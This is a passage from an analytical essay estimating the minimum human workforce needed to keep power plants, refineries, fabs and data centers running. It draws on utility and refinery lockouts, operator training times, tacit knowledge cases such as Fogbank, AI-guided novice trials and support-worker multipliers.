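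Seven nuclear plants had exemptions from work-hour limits by April 23, 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). More followed over the next year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) includes Palo Verde in Arizona, the largest US nuclear plant at the time. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues More COVID-19 Related Regs Exemptions to Nuke Plants* (2021) adds plants in Michigan, Illinois and Pennsylvania. Some owners only expected to lose staff, so the number of exemptions doesn't show how many people worked the longer weeks. The regulator warned that it would shut down any plant whose owner couldn't staff it properly, according to EUCI, an energy training company.

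In June 2012, Entergy locked out about 240 union members at its Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, and other staff ran the plant for about a month. An operator's license covers only a particular plant, so Entergy must have had enough licensed people outside the union to fill the required posts.

Cutting maintenance was easier than cutting operators. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reported that some owners of power plants and grid equipment deferred or canceled maintenance in 2020. Nuclear plants still had to replace spent fuel, so they mostly shortened refueling outages by postponing inspections and repairs that could wait until the next outage.

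NERC (2020) told federal regulators in July that its April review had found no specific threat to the grid. It also warned that deferring maintenance and having operators live on site for long periods could increase risk during the summer and perhaps for longer. More than half of the companies that answered its questions in March had said they would send help to others if asked, but they would be less able to do so if every company were short of people at the same time.

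The effect of postponed work was clearest in France. In April 2020, the nuclear operator EDF cut its forecast for the year's output from at least 375 terawatt-hours to about 300, mainly because the pandemic had disrupted its maintenance schedule. Actual output was about 335. EDF expected the delays to reduce output in the following two years as well.

### Con Edison's managers in the field

Con Edison supplies electricity and gas in New York City and Westchester County, and steam in the city. On July 1, 2012, it locked out 8,000 union members according to *Profiles of significant collective bargaining disputes of 2012* (Ashack, 2013), or 8,500 according to *The Consolidated Edison Lockout* (Parrott, 2012). About 5,000 people took over their work. Con Edison's *Union Contract Negotiations* says that more than half of the company's managers moved to essential field work.

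John Miksad, a senior vice president, described the replacement crew at a state hearing on July 25. Bussanich (2012), in *Con Edison Says Operations Are Running Safely*, reports that it included 1,000 first-line supervisors who had come up through the ranks, 1,500 support staff, 1,200 people in their usual departments and nearly 700 contractors, or about 4,400 people in total. Some retirees also came back. The company gave the crew three-day refresher courses, and they worked 12-hour days, six or seven days a week.

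Miksad said that emergency repairs had become faster:

| Average repair time, early to late July | 2010 | 2011 | 2012, during the lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power outages | 3.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Failed feeder cables | 20.2 hours | 19.2 hours | 14.5 hours |

Crews also reached 91% of reported gas leaks within 30 minutes, up from 87.5% for January to July. These figures come from the company, and the union's president called the testimony false. July 2011 was also a poor month for comparison because a heat wave brought record demand. Still, the improvement is plausible because the company had stopped much of its other work and could send more people to emergencies.

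Con Edison told the state's utility regulator that it had suspended construction on transmission lines, substations and steam plants. It had also cut back on replacing gas mains, surveying for leaks and repairing them. Most meter reading stopped. The company normally used 10 to 14 vehicles to scan the streets every month for stray voltage, which can electrocute people who touch a lamppost or manhole cover. During the lockout it used one vehicle, and at that rate a full scan would have taken 10 to 14 months.

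The safety record during the lockout is harder to judge. The Nation's *‘When We Go Out, the Lights Go Out’* reports that one manager injured his head on July 2 and another badly burned his face on July 4. US utilities then had about 2.8 recorded injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. At that rate, 5,000 people working 72-hour weeks would have two or three injuries in four days, so the two known cases don't show that managers were more accident-prone than regular utility workers. Con Edison's *Commitment to Safety* calls the company's 2012 injury record its best ever, but the lockout covered less than a month of that year.

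Parrott, an economist who opposed the lockout, argued that a lightning strike, a steam explosion or several transformer failures could overwhelm the crew. He quoted a manager who had told *The New York Times*, "As long as nothing major happens, we can maintain the system." When transformers in Bensonhurst, Brooklyn, had problems, the company switched customers from the grid to diesel generators. The union said the company had not used generators on that scale since September 11, 2001.

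The lockout ended before the replacements had to handle a big storm. With severe weather approaching on July 26, the governor brokered a deal to end it. The company and the union agreed that the necessary workers would return immediately to prepare, according to WNYC's *Con Ed, Union Strike Deal to End Lockout*.

A longer lockout at a gas utility went worse. National Grid locked out about 1,250 workers in Massachusetts in June 2018. That October, a mistake raised the pressure too high in gas lines in Woburn, and the company had to cut off gas to about 300 customers. The state then stopped all of National Grid's gas work except emergency repairs and jobs required by law. The lockout ended in January 2019.

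### Refineries run by managers

ExxonMobil locked out 650 workers in Beaumont, Texas, on May 1, 2021, and they returned in March 2022. More than 100 of them worked at a plant that blends and packages motor oil, according to the Texas Observer's *The Battle of Beaumont* (2022), so the refinery lost about 550. The refinery can process about 369,000 barrels of oil a day, more than twice as much as an average US refinery.

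Before the lockout, ExxonMobil trained managers and engineers from around the country and planned to bring in temporary workers one processing unit at a time, according to Inspectioneering (2021). It advertised for 60 temporary operators with at least two years of experience. Weeks earlier, the union had noticed the company installing portable housing on the site, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. labor board impounds ballots in union-removal vote at Exxon refinery* (2021).

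ExxonMobil said in December 2021 that the refinery was running at maximum capacity. Evidence about safety is thin and mostly from partisan sources. The World Socialist Web Site (2021) reported the company's claim that there had been no more incidents than normal, which workers disputed. The Militant, a socialist newspaper, mentioned an "operation upset" on June 25, but upsets also happen at fully staffed refineries.

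The handover also avoided the most dangerous work, which is shutting units down and restarting them. An ExxonMobil witness later told a labor board hearing that the shutdowns and restarts a strike might bring posed a high risk, Hart Energy reports. The replacement crew took over a plant that was already running steadily, so its record is weak evidence of how a small crew would handle a restart after a blackout.

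The national refinery strike of 2015 eventually involved nearly 7,000 workers at about a dozen refineries and a few other plants, but managers and contractors kept almost all of the refineries running. Tesoro shut down its refinery in Martinez, California, where part of the plant was already undergoing maintenance. The company evidently did not want to run the rest with replacement workers while finishing the maintenance.

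In the most recent case, which is still unresolved, BP locked out about 800 workers on March 19, 2026, at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which processes about 440,000 barrels a day. BP's replacements had completed over 80,000 hours of training in the previous year, according to Chemical Processing's *Union Leaders Criticize BP's Lockout of Over 800 Workers at Indiana Refinery* (2026). That is only about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, for each locked-out worker, so the replacements must have relied heavily on what they already knew.

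BP expected the lockout at its Whiting refinery to have no effect on production. FOX 32 Chicago's *BP locks out union workers at Whiting refinery amid contract dispute* reports that on the first day BP said the refinery was operating safely and reliably. The lockout had lasted 218 days by October 23, according to Buganski's *BP Whiting lockout reaches 218 days* (2026). That makes it a long test of running the refinery without its union workers, but BP's assurances date from the first days.

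### Longer hours, postponed work and slack

An emergency crew can be smaller than a normal one for three reasons, and a simple formula separates them:

```
people = (normal hours of work − postponed hours − unneeded hours) / hours per person
```

At Con Edison, 8,500 people working 40-hour weeks would supply 340,000 hours of work a week. The 5,000 replacements would supply 360,000 if they all worked 72-hour weeks, so a crew with 41% fewer people could have worked slightly more hours in total. At 40 hours a week, those 360,000 hours would have required 9,000 people.

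Longer hours can therefore explain the whole cut, even though Con Edison also postponed a lot of work. The replacements were probably slower at unfamiliar jobs, which used up the time saved by postponing work. The comparison is rough, since union members also work overtime and some of the replacements probably had shorter weeks. If only the 4,400 people in Miksad's breakdown worked 72 hours, the total would be about 317,000 hours, 7% below normal.

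How long people can keep up such hours depends on how many accidents and mistakes their employer accepts, because a tired worker is more likely to miss an alarm or open the wrong breaker. When a legislator asked Miksad how long his crew could hold out, he said morale was high. American steel mills kept many workers on 12-hour days until 1923, so long weeks can last for decades in some jobs.

Postponing work saves labor only until the work has to be done. Suppose a plant with 100 mechanics runs with 50 for six months. It saves 25 person-years of work, but if all of that work still needs doing, the plant needs 125 mechanics for the next year to clear the backlog and keep up with regular work. The average over the 18 months is still 100. The real average could be higher because delay can create more work, for example when a leaking seal that nobody replaces ruins the pump.

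Dropping a task saves labor permanently only if the task was never needed, which depends on whom the equipment serves. Con Edison's customers eventually needed their meters read and their service centers open. A workforce that supplied only data centers could drop both tasks permanently, but it would still have to work on transmission lines and substations.

### Would the small crews have lasted?

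The strongest reason for doubt is that every crew borrowed people from elsewhere. Hart Energy reports that ExxonMobil staffed Beaumont with engineers, managers and supervisors from its other plants, and with temporary workers hired locally. If every refinery had lost its operators at once, none would have had staff to lend. Con Edison likewise brought in out-of-state contractors whose home networks were not in trouble.

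While crews were reduced, other companies kept making valves, transformers and diesel, hospitals treated the injured, and farms and shops supplied food. The crews had also learned their trades in fully staffed companies, which a permanent minimum workforce would not have to draw on.

The long lockouts still support a reasonable case that plants are overstaffed. Most routine repairs can't wait ten months. Pumps leak, instruments drift and filters clog in that time, so a refinery that badly neglected these repairs should have lost output before the tenth month. If Beaumont really ran at full capacity throughout, its replacement workers must have done most of the necessary repairs as well as operating the plant. BP also seems to believe that Whiting has more workers than it needs. The union there says the company wants lower staffing levels, although BP would save money even if the remaining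 workers had to do the extra work.

The size of the replacement crew and the hours it worked would show how much slack the regular workforce had. At Beaumont, 262 people on 84-hour weeks could supply as much labor as 550 on ordinary 40-hour weeks, so a replacement crew of that size would have shown no slack. A crew of 150 would have shown a lot, unless it had postponed much of the work. ExxonMobil's claim of full capacity is consistent with either crew size. Even a good record over ten months would leave out most of the major overhauls, which are years apart.

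A company's long-term staffing is better evidence of how far crews can be cut permanently, because they work sustainable hours and can't postpone maintenance forever. Galinsky (2012), writing in *The Militant*, reports that Con Edison employed more than 16,000 people in 1983. If that figure covers the same group as the 8,500 locked out in 2012, the workforce shrank by about 2% a year, which would halve it in roughly 32 years. Some of the drop probably came from moving work to contractors, in which case the number of people needed to run the network fell more slowly.

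## Training replacements and the knowledge that is not written down

A permanent minimum workforce would have to train its own successors, and some of what they need to learn is in no manual.

### How many recruits a small trade needs

In July 2010, the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that the minimum number of people needed to maintain the technology of the time was between 100 million and a billion, partly because small specialties need a steady supply of new people (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). He imagines a niche of only 500 people that has to train 20 a year, plus future trainers (reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*). Those numbers imply careers of 25 years (500 / 20).

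Dropouts and the length of the course add to the number:

```
trainees starting per year = people in the niche / (career in years × share who finish)
people in training         = trainees starting per year × years of training
```

If three-quarters of trainees finish a two-year course, Stross's niche of 500 people has to take on 27 trainees a year and has about 53 in training at any time. With one trainer for every five trainees, it also needs about 11 trainers. Together, the trainees and trainers add about an eighth to the 500.

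A worse problem for a niche of two or three people is that everyone with the skill may happen to leave before a replacement is trained. Suppose each person has a 4% chance of leaving in any year, and a replacement needs two years of learning from somebody who has the skill. In a niche of two, somebody leaves every 12 or 13 years on average, and each time there is an 8% chance that the other person also leaves before the replacement is ready.

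| People with the skill | Niches that lose the skill each year, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 |

These figures assume that people leave independently of each other. Losses would be more common if an accident killed a whole team or if a team's members were all the same age. A minimum workforce should therefore keep at least three people trained in every essential skill, even if there is little work for them. Cross-training can save some labor, because three people who share four skills protect them about as well as 12 specialists would, provided all three get enough practice in each skill.

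Reactor operators are a real example of a small niche. NRC's *Operator Licensing* counts about 3,600 people with active licenses for US power reactors. Each license covers only one plant, so they form about 54 niches, one per site, of around 67 people each. A license expires when the operator leaves the job, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. If operators kept their licenses for 25 years, each site would need fewer than three new operators a year. But many move into management or training much earlier, and if the average stay is ten years, each site needs six or seven.

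Small groups may also lose skills because people copy each other imperfectly. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson on Tasmania, where people gradually lost tools that their ancestors had used. They cite a model by Joseph Henrich in which most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, a few end up better, and the next generation copies the best. The average skill then changes in each generation by

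```
change = −a + b × (0.58 + ln N)
```

where *N* is the number of learners, *a* is how much skill a typical learner fails to pick up, and *b* is how much learners vary. If *a* is five times *b*, the skill survives in a group of about 80 or more. If it is seven times *b*, the group needs about 610.

Farrell notes that the argument rests more on modeling than on evidence. It also fits modern trades poorly, because they have manuals and can measure results. A test engineer can tell that a transformer winding is bad without knowing how to make a good one. Some of Farrell's readers argue that people first built every machine without a manual, so others could build it again with one. Other readers reply that the first builders invented one thing at a time and could get everything else from existing experts.

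### How long training takes

The NRC says the training program for a reactor operator takes 18 to 24 months. Candidates normally also need at least 18 months' experience at a nuclear plant, or 27 months at another type of power plant. Together, these take three to just over four years.

Part of that time may be unnecessary. According to NEI's *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, Duke Energy's six nuclear stations used to take 15 to 24 months to train operators and sometimes struggled to replace those who left. The company redesigned the program and cut it to 12 months. NEI, the industry's trade association, gives a 100% pass rate on the licensing exam as the program's goal but doesn't say how many trainees have passed.

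Grid operators can start sooner. At ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, trainees pass a certification exam, practice on a simulator, learn how to restart the grid after a blackout and shadow experienced operators. Electricity Forum's *How do you replace the retiring experts?* describes a control room that expected training to take 18 months, but most trainees finished in six months. They learned only three of the room's six positions, so training everyone in a small crew to fill every position would take longer.

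The figures for line workers, splicers, winders, jointers and lithography engineers in this table are rough estimates:

| Job | Time before working without close supervision |
|---|---|
| Data center technician | 12 weeks |
| Fiber splicer on land | A few months |
| Grid operator | 6 to 18 months |
| Lithography service engineer | 1 to 2 years, after a technical degree |
| Transformer winder | 1 to 3 years |
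| Subsea cable jointer | 1 to 3 years |
| Reactor operator | 3 to 4 years, including earlier plant experience |
| Power-line worker | About 4 years |

All these training times apply only if experienced people are available to teach. They also cover the whole trade. A line worker's apprenticeship includes dozens of tasks, and someone who only replaced one type of switch could learn that job much faster.

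Several of these trades already have trouble finding recruits. The IEA's 2025 employment report found that advanced economies had 2.4 energy workers close to retirement for each new one under 25. This ratio overstates the gap because many people enter these trades after 25. The IEA found that retirements outnumbered new entrants by 1.7 to 1 in nuclear work and 1.4 to 1 in grid work. If 4% of nuclear workers retired each year and the 1.7 to 1 ratio never improved, the nuclear workforce would take about 40 years to halve.

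Berio (2026) says in *America's Energy Workforce Crisis*, an engineering society column, that the number of US power engineers must double. Much of that need comes from growing demand and new construction, which would not concern a workforce that only maintained existing equipment. Shortages of winders and jointers matter more to such a workforce, because equipment fails whether or not the industry is growing.

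### Skills that manuals don't capture

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents can't pass it on. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how weapons laboratories learn. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and making them again would partly mean reinventing them.

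Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long other countries took to copy the first American bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, they recount that a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

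Tacit knowledge doesn't account for all of those years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The interviews with designers are more direct evidence. By 1995, the American laboratories had design programs with up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that human judgment was still necessary. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling fast.

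In the 2000s, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, had to recreate Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead that the US had stopped making. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by congressional auditors, says that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled its production plant except for a small pilot plant.

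NNSA planned to spend two years relearning how to make Fogbank in a new plant, but the plant opened a year late. In March 2007, the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The problems cost $69 million, of which only $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production and the rest to developing a substitute and keeping the assembly plant ready.

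NNSA denies that it lost the knowledge, in a reply reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency concedes that retirements made the work harder, but says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. GAO also points out that the plant's opening and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time, so lost knowledge may explain only part of the warhead's delay.

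Los Alamos later traced the bad batches to the absence of an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on this impurity, but a modern cleaning step removed it. Better records would not have helped, because the original workers didn't know the impurity mattered.

A company can transfer such knowledge while it still has the experts, as TSMC did at its fab in Arizona. It sent roughly 600 American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training and brought experienced staff to Arizona. In mid-2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC had postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of people who could install the machines, but the fab was running by the end of 2024. TSMC said its yields, the share of chips that work, were comparable to those in Taiwan.

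The transfer therefore succeeded with about one experienced person for each new one. If a disaster left 100 experienced engineers, and each could train one person every 18 months, staffing a 4,000-person fab would take about eight years. This assumes that new engineers could start teaching as soon as they were trained. Each expert might be able to train more people than this, since TSMC was in a hurry and had plenty of experts to send.

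### If every chip worker vanished

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine. He doubts that AI systems would have this knowledge either.

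Cotra first replies that AI companies will already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee wonders how profitable it would be, since replacing the staff would save thousands of salaries but might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

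Cotra's first reply is most convincing for work that already leaves a record. Machine settings, Lee's example, are easy to log, and TSMC reportedly let AI adjust its machines as early as 2021. A transformer winder's sense of how tightly to pull the copper leaves much less data. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, points out that companies have less incentive to automate the many suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, as general AI models took over many kinds of office work at once.

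Her second reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through experiment. That would work even for knowledge nobody ever recorded, such as the impurity in Fogbank. But a wafer takes about three months to finish, so a fab can complete only about 40 consecutive full production runs in ten years. Engineers can test many wafers in parallel and try single steps in days, which eases this limit. Intelligence would reduce the number of experiments needed more than the time each one takes.

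Both replies are about future AI systems rather than current ones. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%.

The longer the existing chips last, the less the delay matters. If chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, about 14% (2.7 million of today's 20 million) would still work after ten years without replacements. If they last 20 years on average, 61% would. An AI could therefore survive a decade of relearning with fewer chips, if people or robots kept the power and cooling running. After 30 years, the shares still working would be 0.2% and 22%.

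### Novices with cameras and earpieces

Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could see their work and tell them what to do. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work gave disappointing results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants received training in safety rules and how to use AI, but not in laboratory technique. They received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

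The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that model the production of a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

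In the internet group, 55% of the novices managed to grow cells, compared with 69% in the AI group, who finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers had expected novices to find this difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so watching someone do a task may teach some physical skills better than written advice does.

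Assembling DNA went badly partly because the AI models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors in explicit knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them, because AI has improved a great deal since the mid-2025 models used in the trial.

The trial is also a weak test of Cotra's idea because the AI models did not direct the work. Participants typed about 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded an image. An AI watching through a camera might point out mistakes that a novice doesn't notice and so can't ask about. On the other hand, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

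Software that monitors the work as it happens has done better on a narrower task. In a trial published in 2021, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software guided how they moved the probe. In 98.8% of patients, the images were good enough for doctors to judge the size and function of the main pumping chamber. The nurses repeated one procedure with one instrument, and the software could score every image immediately, which is faster feedback than most repairs give.

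In a General Electric demonstration, a technician wired a wind turbine's control box 34% faster with instructions displayed in a headset than with the usual method. This was a single trained worker, so the result is weak evidence of how much novices would benefit. Speed also matters less than whether the turbine works afterwards.

These results make the idea most plausible for jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as swapping a server or a pump. Participants in the laboratory trial could try each task as often as they liked, but a person working on a high-voltage line or a toxic gas system may get only one attempt.

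AI guidance would help most with skills that only a few people have, because an AI that could teach a skill could pass it on after the last person who had it died. Guidance would do less to reduce the number of workers needed. If novices guided through earpieces worked half as fast as skilled people, a fab with 680 skilled maintenance workers would need 1,360 novices to replace them.

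## The people who support the core workforce

Core workers and their families need food, water, housing, medical care and police. A workforce that has to last longer than one career also needs schools. The *support multiplier*, *s*, is the number of people doing this work for each core worker.

Support workers, such as bakers and dentists, serve the people in the core workforce. They don't include the suppliers who make steel, chemicals, trucks and spare parts for power plants and data centers. If robots replaced everyone at a data center, the technicians' bakers and dentists could leave, but the people who make its coolant and pumps would have to stay. The estimates for fuel, transformers and chips already include most of the labor in materials and parts, so adding suppliers through a multiplier would count most of that labor twice.

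### Tracing suppliers with an input-output table

Economists trace suppliers with an *input-output table*, which records how much each industry buys from every other. They can't simply add up a chain of purchases, because the chain often runs in a circle. For example, power companies need machinery from manufacturers that themselves need power.

Suppose an economy has only those two industries. For each $1 of output, a power company buys 25 cents' worth of machinery, and a machinery maker buys 20 cents' worth of electricity and 20 cents' worth of other makers' machinery. Data centers buy $150 million of electricity a year. If *E* and *M* are the outputs of the two industries in millions of dollars, then

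```
E = 150 + 0.2 × M
M = 0.25 × E + 0.2 × M
```

The solution is *E* = 160 and *M* = 50. If power companies employ one person per $1 million of output and machinery makers employ three, supplying the data centers' electricity takes 160 people in the power industry and 150 in the machinery industry, or 310 in total. Counting only the $150 million of electricity and the $37.5 million of machinery that power companies buy to produce it would give a total of about 263.

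Real tables cover hundreds of industries, but the method is the same. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011) traces it to the economist Wassily Leontief, who published multipliers for a national economy in 1941. The US government used to publish tables of the jobs needed to produce each $1 million of an industry's output. It removed them in February 2026 because of errors in related data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*.

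Even an accurate table would be a poor guide to a minimum workforce. Analysts who use one normally assume that labor rises and falls in proportion to output. Bess and Ambargis warn that this assumption overstates the number of new jobs when existing employees can work longer hours instead, as Con Edison's managers did during the lockout. A table also measures purchases in dollars, so a $50 seal counts as $50 even if a cooling system stops without it.

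### Why job multipliers don't give the answer

Economic-impact reports usually also count *induced jobs*, which exist because workers spend their wages in shops, restaurants and clinics. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), written for an industry association, estimates that each data center job supported 4.5 other American jobs in 2024, including jobs at suppliers and induced jobs.

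About 38% of those other jobs came from capital spending, mainly on new buildings and equipment. Without them, the figure falls to 2.8. The full figure was 3.7 a year earlier and rose because of the construction boom, while the number of direct jobs hardly changed. The rise doesn't mean that existing technicians needed more food or medical care. PwC also defines the industry broadly enough to count a million direct jobs, most of which don't involve working with AI chips.

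The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* estimates four supplier jobs and 1.7 induced jobs for each job in electric power. The supplier jobs include the work of replacing worn-out equipment, so they overlap heavily with the core workforce.

The induced jobs depend on wages, which makes them a poor support multiplier, even though they look more like one. The institute assumes that a worker on the average wage supports half a job by spending it, and a worker on twice the average supports a whole one. Doubling a plant operator's pay would therefore double the jobs it supports, even if the operator needed no more support than before. The institute's average for all utilities, 4.4 induced jobs, is also higher than its figure for any of the three utility industries it covers. An average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it, so the two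 sets of figures must use different methods.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) recommends the agency's multipliers for estimating the effects of "incremental changes to the local economy". A town could use them to estimate how many jobs a new power plant would add, but they don't show how many people would have to remain to keep the plant running if everyone else were gone.

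Local multipliers can also greatly underestimate how many people support the core workforce. The Upjohn Institute's *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019) puts the immediate total at 1.4 jobs for each job at a new facility, including that job, so only 0.4 are elsewhere in the local economy. Much of the workers' food and medicine comes from outside the area, so the local figure doesn't include the people who produce it.

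Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses data on about 1,500 data centers to compare employment in US counties that got one with employment in places where companies announced a project and then canceled it. Over the ten years after a first large data center opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. In a typical county, this came to 100 to 200 jobs.

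The comparison with canceled projects makes this better evidence of job creation than a multiplier, because companies tend to build data centers in counties that are already growing. But a technician who moves to such a county can use an existing school and hospital, whose staff don't count as new jobs even though the technician's family depends on them.

### Counting support workers per head

A better estimate of *s* starts with the number of support workers that each person needs. Support workers and their children need food and doctors too, so the calculation has to include them. Let *P* be the total population, *e* the share of people who work and *u* the number of support workers per head. The workers must fill all the core jobs and all the support jobs:

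```
e × P = core + u × P
P = core / (e − u)
s = u × P / core = u / (e − u)
```

The same population can also be written as

```
P = core × (1 + s) / e
```

The multiplier rises steeply as *u* approaches *e*. If half the population works, *s* is 1 when a quarter of the population must do support work and 4 when four-tenths must.

The first column of figures in this table is a rough estimate from US employment data. The second is a guess at how far a society could cut support work permanently, and the third is a guess at how far it could cut that work for a few months.

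| Support workers per 1,000 people | US today | Lean but permanent | A few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Food processing, wholesalers and grocery stores | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| Health care | 55 | 25 | 15 |
| Schools, colleges and child care | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Water, sewage and waste | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Building and repairing homes | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Transport and vehicle repair | 15 | 7 | 4 |
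| Police, fire, courts and prisons | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Clothing, medicines and other goods | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Power, gas and telephones for homes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 180 | 95 | 40 |

About 44% of Americans had payroll jobs before the pandemic. With that value for *e*, the three totals give support multipliers of about 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These multipliers leave out suppliers, construction for growth, restaurants, hotels and entertainment, which is the main reason they are far below those in economic-impact reports.

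Health care and education make up more than half of the US total. The lean column cuts health care by more than half. That would mean less treatment, although people in Italy and Spain live longer than Americans with fewer health workers per head. If a fifth of the population is in school, one employee for every ten pupils takes 20 workers per 1,000 people, which leaves five for child care and training in the trades.

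Farming seems to need few workers only because American farms have so much machinery. One US farm worker feeds about 125 people, while the world average is about nine. Replacing the US figure with the world average would raise *s* from 0.7 to about 1.8. A small society that farmed the American way would need diesel, fertilizer and tractor parts, or the people to make them.

The United States also imports much of its clothing, medicine and household equipment, so its employment figures leave out some support workers. If foreign workers added a quarter to the total of 180, *s* would be about 1.

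These ratios don't hold for very small groups, because some support posts must be filled regardless of the group's size. An emergency ward with ten posts needs 48 people on normal rotation. At 25 health workers per 1,000 people, a town of 3,000 has only 75, so the ward would take nearly two-thirds of them. The town would have to accept worse care or employ more health workers per person.

### Lists of essential workers

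The pandemic produced another set of estimates. In March 2020, CISA, the US agency responsible for infrastructure security, listed the kinds of workers who should keep working during lockdowns. Its *Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* (2020) describes the list as "intended to be overly inclusive". The list was advisory, and states could write their own.

Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* matched the list to industries and estimated that these employed 49 to 62 million people, or 34% to 43% of US workers. The LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* matched it to occupations instead and counted 104 million, or 71%. CEPR (2020), a think tank, counted more than 30 million workers in six "frontline" industries, which its *Workers in Frontline Industries in Chicago and Illinois* lists as groceries and drugstores, public transit,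 trucking and post, building cleaning, health care, and child care and social services.

If a share *f* of all workers does support work, the support multiplier is *f* / (1 − *f*):

| Count | Share of US workers | Support multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| CEPR | 21% | 0.3 |
| Brookings | 34% to 43% | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| LMI Institute | 71% | 2.4 |

The highest figure is probably so high in large part because it counts workers by occupation. A count of stock clerks, for example, includes those in furniture stores as well as those in grocery stores. CDC's *About the Essential Worker Code Set* explains that CISA's list mixed industries, occupations and supply chains, so researchers had to interpret it for themselves.

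Even the middle estimate is too high as a measure of support, because it includes many people who belong in the core workforce, such as power plant operators and telecommunications technicians. But it also leaves out education, which lowers it. The lockdowns closed most schools, and Brookings worked from the first version of CISA's list, not the August 2020 version, which includes education according to CDC. These errors partly offset each other, so the close match with the multiplier of 0.7 from the per-head count is partly luck.

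A range of 0.3 to 2 for *s* seems reasonable for a permanent workforce. The low end requires mechanised farms and much less health care than Americans have now, while the high end allows for less productive farms or a small population. If *e* is 0.44, the society would have a total population of 3,000 to 6,800 for every 1,000 core workers, or about 3,900 if *s* is 0.7.

### How many people a technological society needs

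Other writers start from the whole of modern technology. Charles Stross estimated that it needs 100 million to a billion people, partly because small trades have to train recruits. He based the upper figure on the places that supplied the technology in 2010, listed in the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution as North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. For the lower figure, he argued that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that mining, refining and higher education would need many more people.

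The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted Stross's question on Marginal Revolution, answered a slightly different question, about living standards. He guessed that a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer without the rest of the world, because even very poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports. He thought that if the survivors included today's proportion of poor people, maintaining current living standards would take far more than a billion people.

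The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), argues from history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. He points out that in the late 20th century the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980.
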